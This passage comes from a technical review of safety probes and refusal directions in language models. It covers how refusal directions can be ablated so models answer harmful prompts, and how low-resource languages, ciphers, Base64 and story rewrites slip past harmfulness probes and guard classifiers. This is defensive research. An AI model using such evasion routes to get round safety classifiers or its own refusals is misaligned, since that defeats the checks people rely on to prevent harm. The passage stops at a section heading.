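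GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts so they no longer followed the originals' phrasing. For AdvBench, the share that the Llama 3.1 8B probe flagged fell from 79.4% to 4.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended on instruction patterns, the typical phrasing and structure of harmful requests, and they name trigger words as a second cue. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

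The evidence that these particular probes rely on instruction patterns is strong, since "How to make a bread" contains no alarming word and no harm. But the paraphrasing experiment is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless prompts. A probe that classified everything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would get the same excellent score and be useless against a paraphrased attack.

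They also asked the models whether the original prompts were safe, and the models classified 96.5 to 100% of them correctly. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. That's plausible, but they asked the models only about the original prompts, where classifying by word counts also works well. The altered prompts would have been a better test of understanding.

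*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The probes used the difference between average activations on AdvBench and Alpaca, in five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 99.6% on the usual kind of test, but fell to 70.1–86.0% on 70 matched pairs. On those pairs, the original thresholds still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. With new thresholds chosen from matched pairs, the average error rate was still 23–33%.

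The probes detected some of the difference in harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of the pairs. But scores often differed more between topics than within pairs, so a harmless question about malware could score higher than a harmful question about something else.

How much a probe depends on alarming words also seems to vary with how it is built. Schwarz's probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged few of the XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40 to 80% on the same collection. Schwarz used middle or late layers and combined activations from every token. Wang and colleagues used only the last token in the last layer, with a different kind of classifier.

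New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs in three of the models recovered the distinction, so the activations already contained the necessary information. The original training prompts hadn't required a probe to use it, because harm, topic and phrasing varied together in them.

### What better data and better probes can achieve

If narrow data is the main problem, careful training should help even on difficult inputs. The most detailed public test of this is Kramár and colleagues' work on cyberattack probes for Gemini. They trained the probes on data from several sources, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They then tested them on ordinary coding requests, multi-turn conversations, prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. They don't list other languages or encodings among these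 tests.

The table compares a simple linear probe, the design selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that was asked to judge each prompt. Lower values are better throughout.

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, plain attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
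| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions resembling attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations resembling attacks | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

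The linear probe fails on long prompts mainly because it averages its score over all tokens, not because of wording. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the surrounding text can't dilute the request. Adding long prompts to the training data also helps. Another design missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when the training data included long ones, but training then cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

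Two rows bear more directly on wording. The selected probe flagged only 6.7% of the harmless security questions, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks, and did better on them than Gemini 2.5 Flash. It therefore probably does more than look for alarming words. The stories keep the harm but change the wording, which is roughly the half missing from Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment. The probe missed 42.5% of them, five times its miss rate on plain attacks. Some of that increase reflects deliberate evasion, because the researchers had optimised the story-writing instructions to get past safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more than twice as many stories as plain attacks. Even so, the probe's ability to recognise harm clearly depends on how the harm is expressed.

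Pairing the probe with a language model helps with unclear cases. The probe alone classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of this kind can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, if an encoded attack gets a very low probe score, it will be passed as harmless without being sent to Flash.

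*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) measures the effects of a probe's design and its training data separately. With standard training data, a new design caught a median of 91% of successful attacks, compared with 79% for a standard probe, but it still flagged most harmless prompts that closely resembled attacks. Changing the training data as well reduced these false alarms and raised detection slightly, to 95%.

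Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, matched prompts most closely. They built six datasets of up to a million examples from pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share nearly all their words. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing convincing "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money". When a word kept appearing under one label, they used it under the other label in later pairs, so that no single word would reveal the label.

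Across 20 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes improved with more labels and with larger models. The effect of size was clearest on the dataset of true and false statements, where AUROC for the Qwen2.5 family rose from 82% in the smallest model to 94.4% in the largest. The largest model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best result, compared with 8,200 for the smallest. Error on harmful requests also fell steadily as the Qwen2.5 models grew. Since individual words no longer predict the label, the most likely explanation is that larger models represent the relevant distinctions more clearly and probes can read them.

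### Reliance on wording and narrow training data

Wang and colleagues argue that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. They tested many models, several layers and three kinds of classifier, but trained each probe on a single pair of datasets. They never trained a probe on data in which wording and harm varied independently. When other researchers did, their probes made distinctions that Wang and colleagues' probes had missed. The results from Wang and colleagues are convincing evidence that probes built in the usual way rely on wording, but weak evidence that this reliance is unavoidable.

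Narrow data is the better general explanation, but large datasets can be narrow too. Fomin's 105,000 prompts came from many sources and still left a gap of 8 to 16 points. A few hundred well-matched pairs may separate harm from wording better than another large collection of attacks, though the stories in the Gemini tests show that even careful data doesn't completely remove the dependence on wording.

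For ciphers, it also matters whether a probe responds to a topic or to its vocabulary. Schwarz's probes flagged legitimate questions about malware along with harmful ones. A probe that responds to the topic of malware could still flag an encoded request if the model had decoded it, but a probe that responds to the word "malware" could not. English tests can't easily distinguish these probes, because English requests about a topic nearly always use its usual words. Tests in other languages, such as those in OMNIGUARD, and in ciphers can distinguish them.

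## Refusal directions across languages

Tests in other languages can also show whether a refusal direction found in English depends on English wording. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "safety-aligned language", ran the broadest early test and concluded that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages. (In this section, "Wang" always refers to this team, not the one that trained probes on English datasets.) Later studies mostly support that claim, but a shared direction provides weaker protection than the claim suggests.

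### Ablating and adding directions in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse from English prompts, taking the harmful ones from AdvBench and two similar collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. In each language, they extracted refusal directions much as Arditi and colleagues had in English, and tested them on 572 harmful prompts.

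Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, its lowest rate, and 82.9% in Yoruba, its highest. Its second-highest rate was 29.2%, in Korean. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 9.6% in English and 74.0% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied least often of the three, with 0.4% in English, 56.6% in Yoruba and at most 7.9% in every other language.

The researchers then ablated the English direction while the models answered prompts in all 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in every safety-aligned language, including in models that had refused reliably. It rose even in Yoruba, from 57% to 87% in Gemma 2 9B. The effect depends on choosing the right direction. In English, ablating the selected direction cut Llama's refusal rate from 99% to 2% and hardly changed its score on a general knowledge test. Ablating a difference vector from another token position instead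 gave a refusal rate of 100%.

This result alone could also occur if the model translates everything into English before deciding whether to refuse. So Wang and colleagues also extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Ablating any one of these raised compliance to about 90% or higher in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but those from Yoruba mostly did not. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found strong transfer both ways between English and Chinese in LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text strictly from left to right, so the sharing is not limited to the usual kind of language model.

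Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful prompts in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception: compliance fell from 58% to 28%.

### What ablation and addition can show

Ablating a refusal direction can only change the outcome for requests the model would otherwise refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 98 of the 572 Yoruba prompts and answered the other 474. If it answers those 98 after ablation, the refusals depended on the direction. The experiment can't show why the model answered the other 474.

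If ablating the direction stops a model from refusing in a given language, then refusal in that language depends on the direction. This doesn't show that a harmful request in that language will activate it.

Adding the refusal direction leaves the same gap. If it makes a model refuse a request in Yoruba, the later layers can turn that signal into a refusal when a researcher supplies it. The request alone evidently didn't produce enough of the signal, because the model hadn't refused before the direction was added.

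### Does poor separation explain the failures?

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues compared the refusal directions from different languages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The directions were close to parallel at the layer and token position where ablation worked best. But the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in other languages than in English, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two groups. On this account, the failures come from this weaker separation rather than from a wrong refusal direction.

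One experiment supports the idea that a prompt's position in activation space affects whether the model refuses it. The researchers took the average activation on harmful prompts that a model had answered and subtracted the average on those it had refused. They then shifted the activations of individual prompts along this difference, in six languages other than English and Yoruba. Shifting answered prompts towards the refused group cut compliance from 100% to between 0 and 25%. Shifting refused prompts towards the answered group raised compliance from 0 to between 20 and 100%.

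To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and *b* its average distance from the prompts in the other group. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A language's score is the average over its prompts. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. If poor separation causes the failures, languages with low scores should have high compliance rates.

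| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% | 0.29 | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

In Gemma, the extremes fit the prediction. English has the highest silhouette score and the lowest compliance, while Yoruba has the lowest score and the highest compliance. In Llama, English fits but the other languages don't. Yoruba has a higher score than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Among the five non-English languages in the table, higher scores tend to go with higher compliance.

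Wang and colleagues noticed the problem with Yoruba and suggested that its harmful prompts form a compact group that is poorly separated from the harmless one. That is plausible, since a compact group makes *a* small and so raises the silhouette score. But then the score doesn't measure the kind of separation their explanation depends on. It is a ratio of distances, so it would stay the same if every activation were half as large, or if all of them shifted by the same amount. Either change could leave harmful requests short of the point where the model refuses. The score also counts distance in every dimension, including those unrelated to refusal.

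The prompts may also make the result harder to interpret, because AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic as well as harmfulness. A model that understands enough Yoruba to tell a request about weapons from one about recipes could separate the two sets of prompts without representing harm in a way that leads to refusal.

The silhouette scores are therefore poor evidence that the harm signal is too weak outside English, though they don't refute it. A better test would measure how far prompts lie along the refusal direction.

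### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so its results could have been specific to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, a close relative of Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian. The model, Qwen2.5 14B, complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

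Adding the English direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, it turned slightly more than half of the harmful answers into refusals. Compliance in Yoruba fell by almost the same proportion in Gemma 2 9B, from 58% to 28%. Partial recovery may be typical of languages in which a model rarely refuses by itself, but three cases in two models are too few to establish that.

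The ablation results are harder to read because of a ceiling effect. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so a language that starts near 100% has little room to rise. Ablating the English direction raised compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian, but by only 10 in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik, which makes it look as if the direction hardly mattered in those two languages. To correct for this, Ivanova divides each change by the largest increase that was possible:

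normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A value of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. For the English direction in Bashkir, the result is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81. The model refused about 69 of 572 prompts before ablation and about 13 afterwards, so most of its few refusals in Bashkir depended on the English direction.

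The correction also shows where high compliance mostly reflects a high baseline. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir only from 87.9% to 89.5%, a normalized effect of (0.895 − 0.879) / 0.121 = 0.13. Ablating Bashkir's own direction lowered compliance to 72.2%, a normalized effect of (0.722 − 0.879) / 0.121 = −1.30.

The table gives the compliance rate after each ablation, with the normalized effect in brackets.

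| Source of the ablated direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
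| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Refusal directions from English work in all four languages, whereas those from Bashkir and Tajik work poorly even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model refuses in the source language. That seems right, but the further claim that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to reliably affect refusal in any language is too strong. Ablating the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian, from 24.7% to 71.9%, so it must contain much of what controls refusal in Belarusian.

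The normalized effect also needs careful interpretation because its denominator is tiny when the baseline is near 100%, which turns small random differences into large effects. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for Bashkir compliance after ablating the Belarusian direction runs from 86.9% to 92.1%. That corresponds to a normalized effect anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35, even if the baseline is exactly right. Negative values also have no natural lower limit. The −1.30 represents a fall in compliance of 16 percentage points, which is too large to be chance but less dramatic than it looks on a scale with a maximum of 1. It is unclear why removing a supposed refusal direction should make the model refuse more.

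Silhouette scores fit the separation account much better here than they did in Llama. They were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir, almost the reverse order of the compliance rates. But Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.29 for Yoruba in Qwen2.5 7B. Since the score for one language can differ threefold between two models of the same family, it would be unwise to rely heavily on it in either study.

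Ivanova also found that how closely a language's refusal direction aligns with the English one depends on the layer. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it, but the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to it (cosine about −0.01). Bashkir's alignment with English peaked at around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. A detector that reads only layer 30 could therefore miss a signal at other layers.

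The study covered one model and three languages. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine-translated prompts, a method that is more reliable for Belarusian and Tajik than for Bashkir.

### How far directions agree in low-resource languages

Other researchers have compared directions across languages without relying on ablation, and their answers differ widely. The lowest agreement comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated an existing set of prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and had native speakers correct the translations. For each language they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, and calculated how much of the English difference remained:

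retained share = (r_en · r_other) / (r_en · r_en)

The retained share equals the cosine between the English and non-English differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it depends on both direction and size. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the share was 27% and the cosine was 0.46, so the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one (0.27 / 0.46).

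Oppong and colleagues take these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages, but a low cosine can occur without a separate refusal mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful English prompts lie 10 units further along the refusal direction than harmless ones. In Twi, they lie only 1 unit further, but the two sets also differ by 5 units in an unrelated direction, perhaps because of their topics. The cosine between the Twi difference and the refusal direction is then 1 / √(1² + 5²) = 0.20, and the retained share is 10%. The model might still refuse in Twi if someone added the English direction. The low figures do show that harmful requests in these languages produce very little of the English refusal signal, at least at the layer Oppong and colleagues examined.

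*Minionese* reports a similar result using harmful and harmless prompts that match in structure and length. It starts from the English refusal direction and optimises it to separate the two kinds of prompt in both English and other languages. The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the optimised direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages for Qwen2.5 7B, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the lowest-resource group (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), the gap was close to zero in all three models tested. Further directions that separated English prompts either didn't improve separation in other languages or made it worse, so only one direction seems to be shared.

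The agreement is much closer in a model built for the languages in question. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam 30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the direction from harmless to harmful was nearly the same in English as in each Indian language, with a cosine of about 0.90. But the vector from harmless to harmful had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, so the signal was about a third weaker in those languages.

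A direction can also encode more than refusal. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the features that predicted harmful or safe answers pointed in similar directions to features that identify the language, especially in late layers. Removing safety features could therefore change the language of the reply as well as its content. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that how universal refusal is depends on the model's architecture.

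### Harmful requests that score high, but not high enough

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) is the most direct test of the separation account. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and groups them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

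Aziz and colleagues computed a single refusal direction from all ten high-resource languages together and confirmed that ablating it reduced refusal. They then scored prompts in every language by r·x, their position along that direction. Harmful prompts ranked well above harmless ones in low-resource languages, with AUROC above 85% in most languages and well above chance in all of them, even in some where the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so more of them fell outside the range where the models usually refuse.

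Here real models behave like the invented example at the start of the report. The ranking is intact, but the scores are too low. This also suggests why the silhouette scores were misleading. In Llama, the problem with Yoruba may be low scores more than an unclear boundary between the two groups.

The addition experiments fit this account. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to Qwen2.5 7B at increasing strengths, refusal rates peaked at a higher strength in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

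The high AUROC may overstate how well the direction tracks harm, however. It comes from comparing AdvBench-like prompts with Alpaca prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, and a direction that tracked the topic or style of a request could also rank these correctly. The near-zero gaps in *Minionese*, which used matched pairs, may be a better measure of how strongly the models represent harm in Yoruba. Both results can be true, since a very small gap still gives a high AUROC if the scores within each group vary even less.

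Oppong and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with this. In Qwen2.5, they found that harmful Swahili prompts lay slightly *less* far along the English direction than harmless ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts ranked higher in every language. The studies used almost the same layer, 16 in one and 15 in the other, but different prompts and directions. Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues used ten languages. Running both sets of prompts through the same procedure would show which difference matters.

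Poor translation could also produce weak signals, because a garbled request may no longer be clearly harmful. Wang and colleagues translated the harmful prompts back into English and measured their similarity to the originals on a scale of 0 to 100. Yoruba scored 72, and the other reported languages scored 82 to 91. But in a similar check by Aziz and colleagues, Yoruba scored about 92, close to the other low-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues found some of the weakest signals even though native speakers had corrected their translations. Translation errors probably contribute to the weak signals without being the main cause.

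Yoruba is an awkward test case because some models also refuse many harmless prompts in it. Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals there may have little to do with safety. Gemma 2 9B refused 30.4% of the harmless Yoruba prompts. In the other five low-resource languages, the three models refused an average of only 6.5% of harmless prompts. PolyRefuse's original test set contains only harmful prompts, so Wang and colleagues' compliance rates can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

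### Adding the missing signal

If harmful requests in a low-resource language activate the refusal direction too weakly, but the model still responds to that direction, a developer could add more of it to the activations. Adding the same amount for every request also makes models refuse harmless ones, so Aziz and colleagues added the direction only when a small classifier, working on the same activations, labeled the prompt harmful. When it labeled the prompt harmless, they ablated the direction.

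The measure of success was selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The table shows averages over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
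| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain required no examples from the low-resource language. In Llama, the method made results worse unless such examples were included. With the examples, the three models together refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones.

Both models still answered some harmful requests after the direction was added, but for different reasons. The classifier had misjudged 94% of these requests in Gemma, whereas it had correctly flagged 68% of them in Qwen. Amharic was the worst case. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, yet Qwen still answered more than half of all the harmful Amharic prompts after the addition. A weak signal therefore can't be the whole explanation in Qwen, because strengthening it often didn't produce a refusal. The paper's title, which attributes the problem to action rather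 than representation, fits Qwen better than Gemma.

Kompella and Mahajan got a comparable result in Sarvam 30B. They added the shared harm direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. They distinguish this direction from the one that produces the refusal itself. Adding it turned 65% of the harmful answers in Indian languages into refusals and made the model refuse 4% of the harmless prompts it had previously answered. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that amplifying individual neurons associated with safety in English also lowered the rate of harmful answers in several other languages.

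The most striking figures, from *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026), are unreliable. Faruna reports that the English direction raised refusal of harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 70B by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, but didn't measure how many harmless prompts the model then refused. In Llama 3 8B, the same method led to refusal of 96 to 100% of harmless prompts. In the smaller models, most of the apparent refusals were statements that the model didn't understand the language. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For Arabic in Llama 3 8B, Faruna reports a starting refusal rate of 90% and a rise of 21 points, which would bring the rate above 100%.

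Arabic refusals fell by 20 points in the 70B model and by 10 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues had found that adding the English direction reduced compliance across the languages they tested, including Arabic. Faruna added the direction differently and used different prompts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, developers who want to add an English direction in another language should first test it in that language on both harmful and harmless requests.

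## Harmfulness probes across languages

A harmfulness probe has to work with whatever signal a prompt produces, whereas adding a refusal direction can make up for a weak signal. The best-known attempt to build a probe for many languages is OMNIGUARD, by Verma and colleagues, which appeared at a conference in November 2025 under the title *MULTIGUARD*. Its main classifier was trained on 37 languages and ciphers, so most of its results show how well a multilingual probe extends to more languages, not how well a safeguard built from English does. Tests of probes trained on English alone are rarer, and their results are less encouraging.

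### Choosing the layer where translations agree

Verma and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should transfer best from a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar activations. To find that layer, they took sentences in 53 natural languages from Flores200, a collection of translated text, and also encoded the English sentences in 20 ways, including alphabet-shift ciphers and Base64. They ran everything through Llama 3.3 70B and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. For English sentences e₁, e₂, … and their translations l₁, l₂, …, they calculated:

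U-Score = (mean of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ)) − (mean of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j)

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translations of other sentences. The second term is subtracted because all the activations in a layer may resemble each other. In an invented example, a layer where translation pairs have a similarity of 0.90 and unrelated pairs 0.85 has a U-Score of only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.60 and 0.20 scores 0.40, and its activations can be used to match sentences to their translations much more reliably.

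For natural languages, the U-Score peaked at layer 57 of 81. To check this choice of layer, Verma and colleagues also trained classifiers on three other layers and compared their accuracy on four collections that mix harmful and harmless text. Average accuracy was 73.4% for layer 57, 68.3% for layer 75, 64.4% for layer 10 and 59.1% for the last layer. This supports the broad-transfer view that some layers are much more language-neutral than others, though four layers are a small sample.

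A good U-Score doesn't guarantee that a probe's threshold will transfer between languages, because each sentence can stay closest to its own translation even if switching languages shifts every probe score by the same amount.

### Training on 37 languages and ciphers

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers, so, unlike a linear probe, it can learn a curved boundary. Verma and colleagues started with 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and translated or encoded them. They trained the classifier on 29 natural languages and 8 ciphers, about 103,000 examples, and kept the other 24 natural languages and 12 ciphers for testing.

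Average accuracy was 86.2% on all 53 natural languages, 73.1% on all 20 ciphers, and 81.9% on the 36 languages and ciphers left out of training. Classifying AdvBench took 0.04 seconds, against 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model.

The training data included close relatives of many of the unseen languages, such as Bosnian for Croatian and Serbian, Thai for Lao, and Indonesian for Malay. Eight of the 12 unseen ciphers shift the alphabet by a fixed number of places, as do six of the eight in training. So 81.9% probably overestimates how well the method would do on languages or ciphers unlike those in training, and it is a poor guide to what a developer with only English examples could expect.

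### Accuracy and false alarms

The averages come from seven English test collections, which Verma and colleagues translated and encoded. Five contain only harmful prompts, so a detector can't raise a false alarm on them. The other two are about half harmful and half harmless. The table compares OMNIGUARD with a hypothetical detector that flags every prompt.

| Test collection | English | All 73 languages and ciphers | 36 unseen | Flag everything |
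|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful only) | 92.0% | 89.1% | 86.5% | 100% |
| ForbiddenQuestions (harmful only) | 93.3% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful only) | 93.0% | 89.6% | 86.4% | 100% |
| SaladBench (harmful only) | 90.2% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 100% |
| AdvBench (harmful only) | 90.0% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity Jigsaw (mixed) | 93.2% | 76.7% | 72.8% | about 50% |
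| Toxic Text (mixed) | not reported | 75.1% | 71.4% | about 50% |
| Average of all seven | – | 84.9% | 81.9% | about 86% |

Flagging everything would score slightly better on average than OMNIGUARD, even though OMNIGUARD does far better than chance on the mixed collections. The average is therefore a poor measure of the classifier.

The mixed collections also suggest where the errors are. When half the prompts are harmful, accuracy is:

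accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-positive rate) / 2

On Toxicity Jigsaw, the miss rate and false-positive rate therefore add up to about 14 percentage points in English and 47 across all languages and ciphers, a rise of 33 points. On the five harmful-only collections, the miss rate rose by 3 or 4 points. If it rose by a similar amount on Jigsaw, the false-positive rate must have risen by roughly 30 points. This is only an estimate, because Jigsaw consists of online comments, and toxic comments may be harder to recognise in translation than harmful requests. Still, much of OMNIGUARD's apparent success outside English probably depends on flagging harmless text as well.

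OMNIGUARD's lead over PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, comes entirely from the collections where false alarms don't count. PolyGuard averaged only 66.1% across the seven collections, but it scored slightly higher than OMNIGUARD on the two that mix harmful and harmless text, with 78.3% on Jigsaw and 76.5% on Toxic Text.

OMNIGUARD's reported averages also seem to contain an error. Weighting its 86.2% for natural languages and 73.1% for ciphers by the number of each gives 82.6% overall, not the reported 84.9%. The same calculation gives the reported overall figures for PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and AegisGuard, so the discrepancy is probably a mistake in OMNIGUARD's figures and not a different way of averaging.

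### Ciphers and the model's comprehension

OMNIGUARD's average accuracy of 73% on ciphers is the hardest result to interpret, because random flagging could produce it. A detector that flagged a random 82% of encoded prompts would be right on 82% of the prompts in the five harmful-only collections and half of those in the two mixed ones, for an average of (5 × 82 + 2 × 50) / 7 = 73%. Separate cipher results for the mixed collections would show whether OMNIGUARD did better than that.

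The stricter version of AegisGuard, a guard model, scored 83.2% on ciphers, 10 points more than OMNIGUARD. It may have flagged text just for being garbled, since flagging everything would score about 86%. Most of the other guard models scored between 14 and 25%, and flagging nothing would score about 14%. These differences probably reflect each detector's default response to unreadable text more than any ability to decode it.

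Verma and colleagues also tested how well Llama 3.3 70B understands each language or cipher by translating or encoding sentences from film reviews and asking the model whether each was positive or negative. Harm detection was generally more accurate where sentiment classification was more accurate, as the comprehension view predicts. But in some cases detection was fairly accurate even though sentiment classification was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

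The simpler explanation for those cases is the imbalance in the test collections. A probe that flags most of the text it can't read will look accurate on harmful prompts, but it gets no such advantage on the sentiment test. The probe may also be finding harm in text the model can't use, which is possible because answering a question about a sentence requires more than representing its meaning.

A classifier trained on ciphers could also detect harmful requests without the model ever decoding them. A letter-substitution cipher always turns the same word into the same string, so the classifier could learn which strings are common in harmful examples. This wouldn't work for a shift the classifier hadn't seen in training. A correlation across 73 languages and ciphers therefore fits the comprehension view but isn't strong support for it, especially since most of the ciphers may cluster at the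 low end of both scales.

An experiment on images shows a clearer failure. Verma and colleagues built a version of OMNIGUARD on Molmo 7B, which accepts images, and tested it on pictures of harmful text. It caught every request when the text was rotated or mirrored, but only 0.4% of requests when the text was in Base64. A model this small might well be unable to read Base64 from a picture, in which case there was no meaning for the classifier to detect.

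### An English-only classifier on requests rewritten as code

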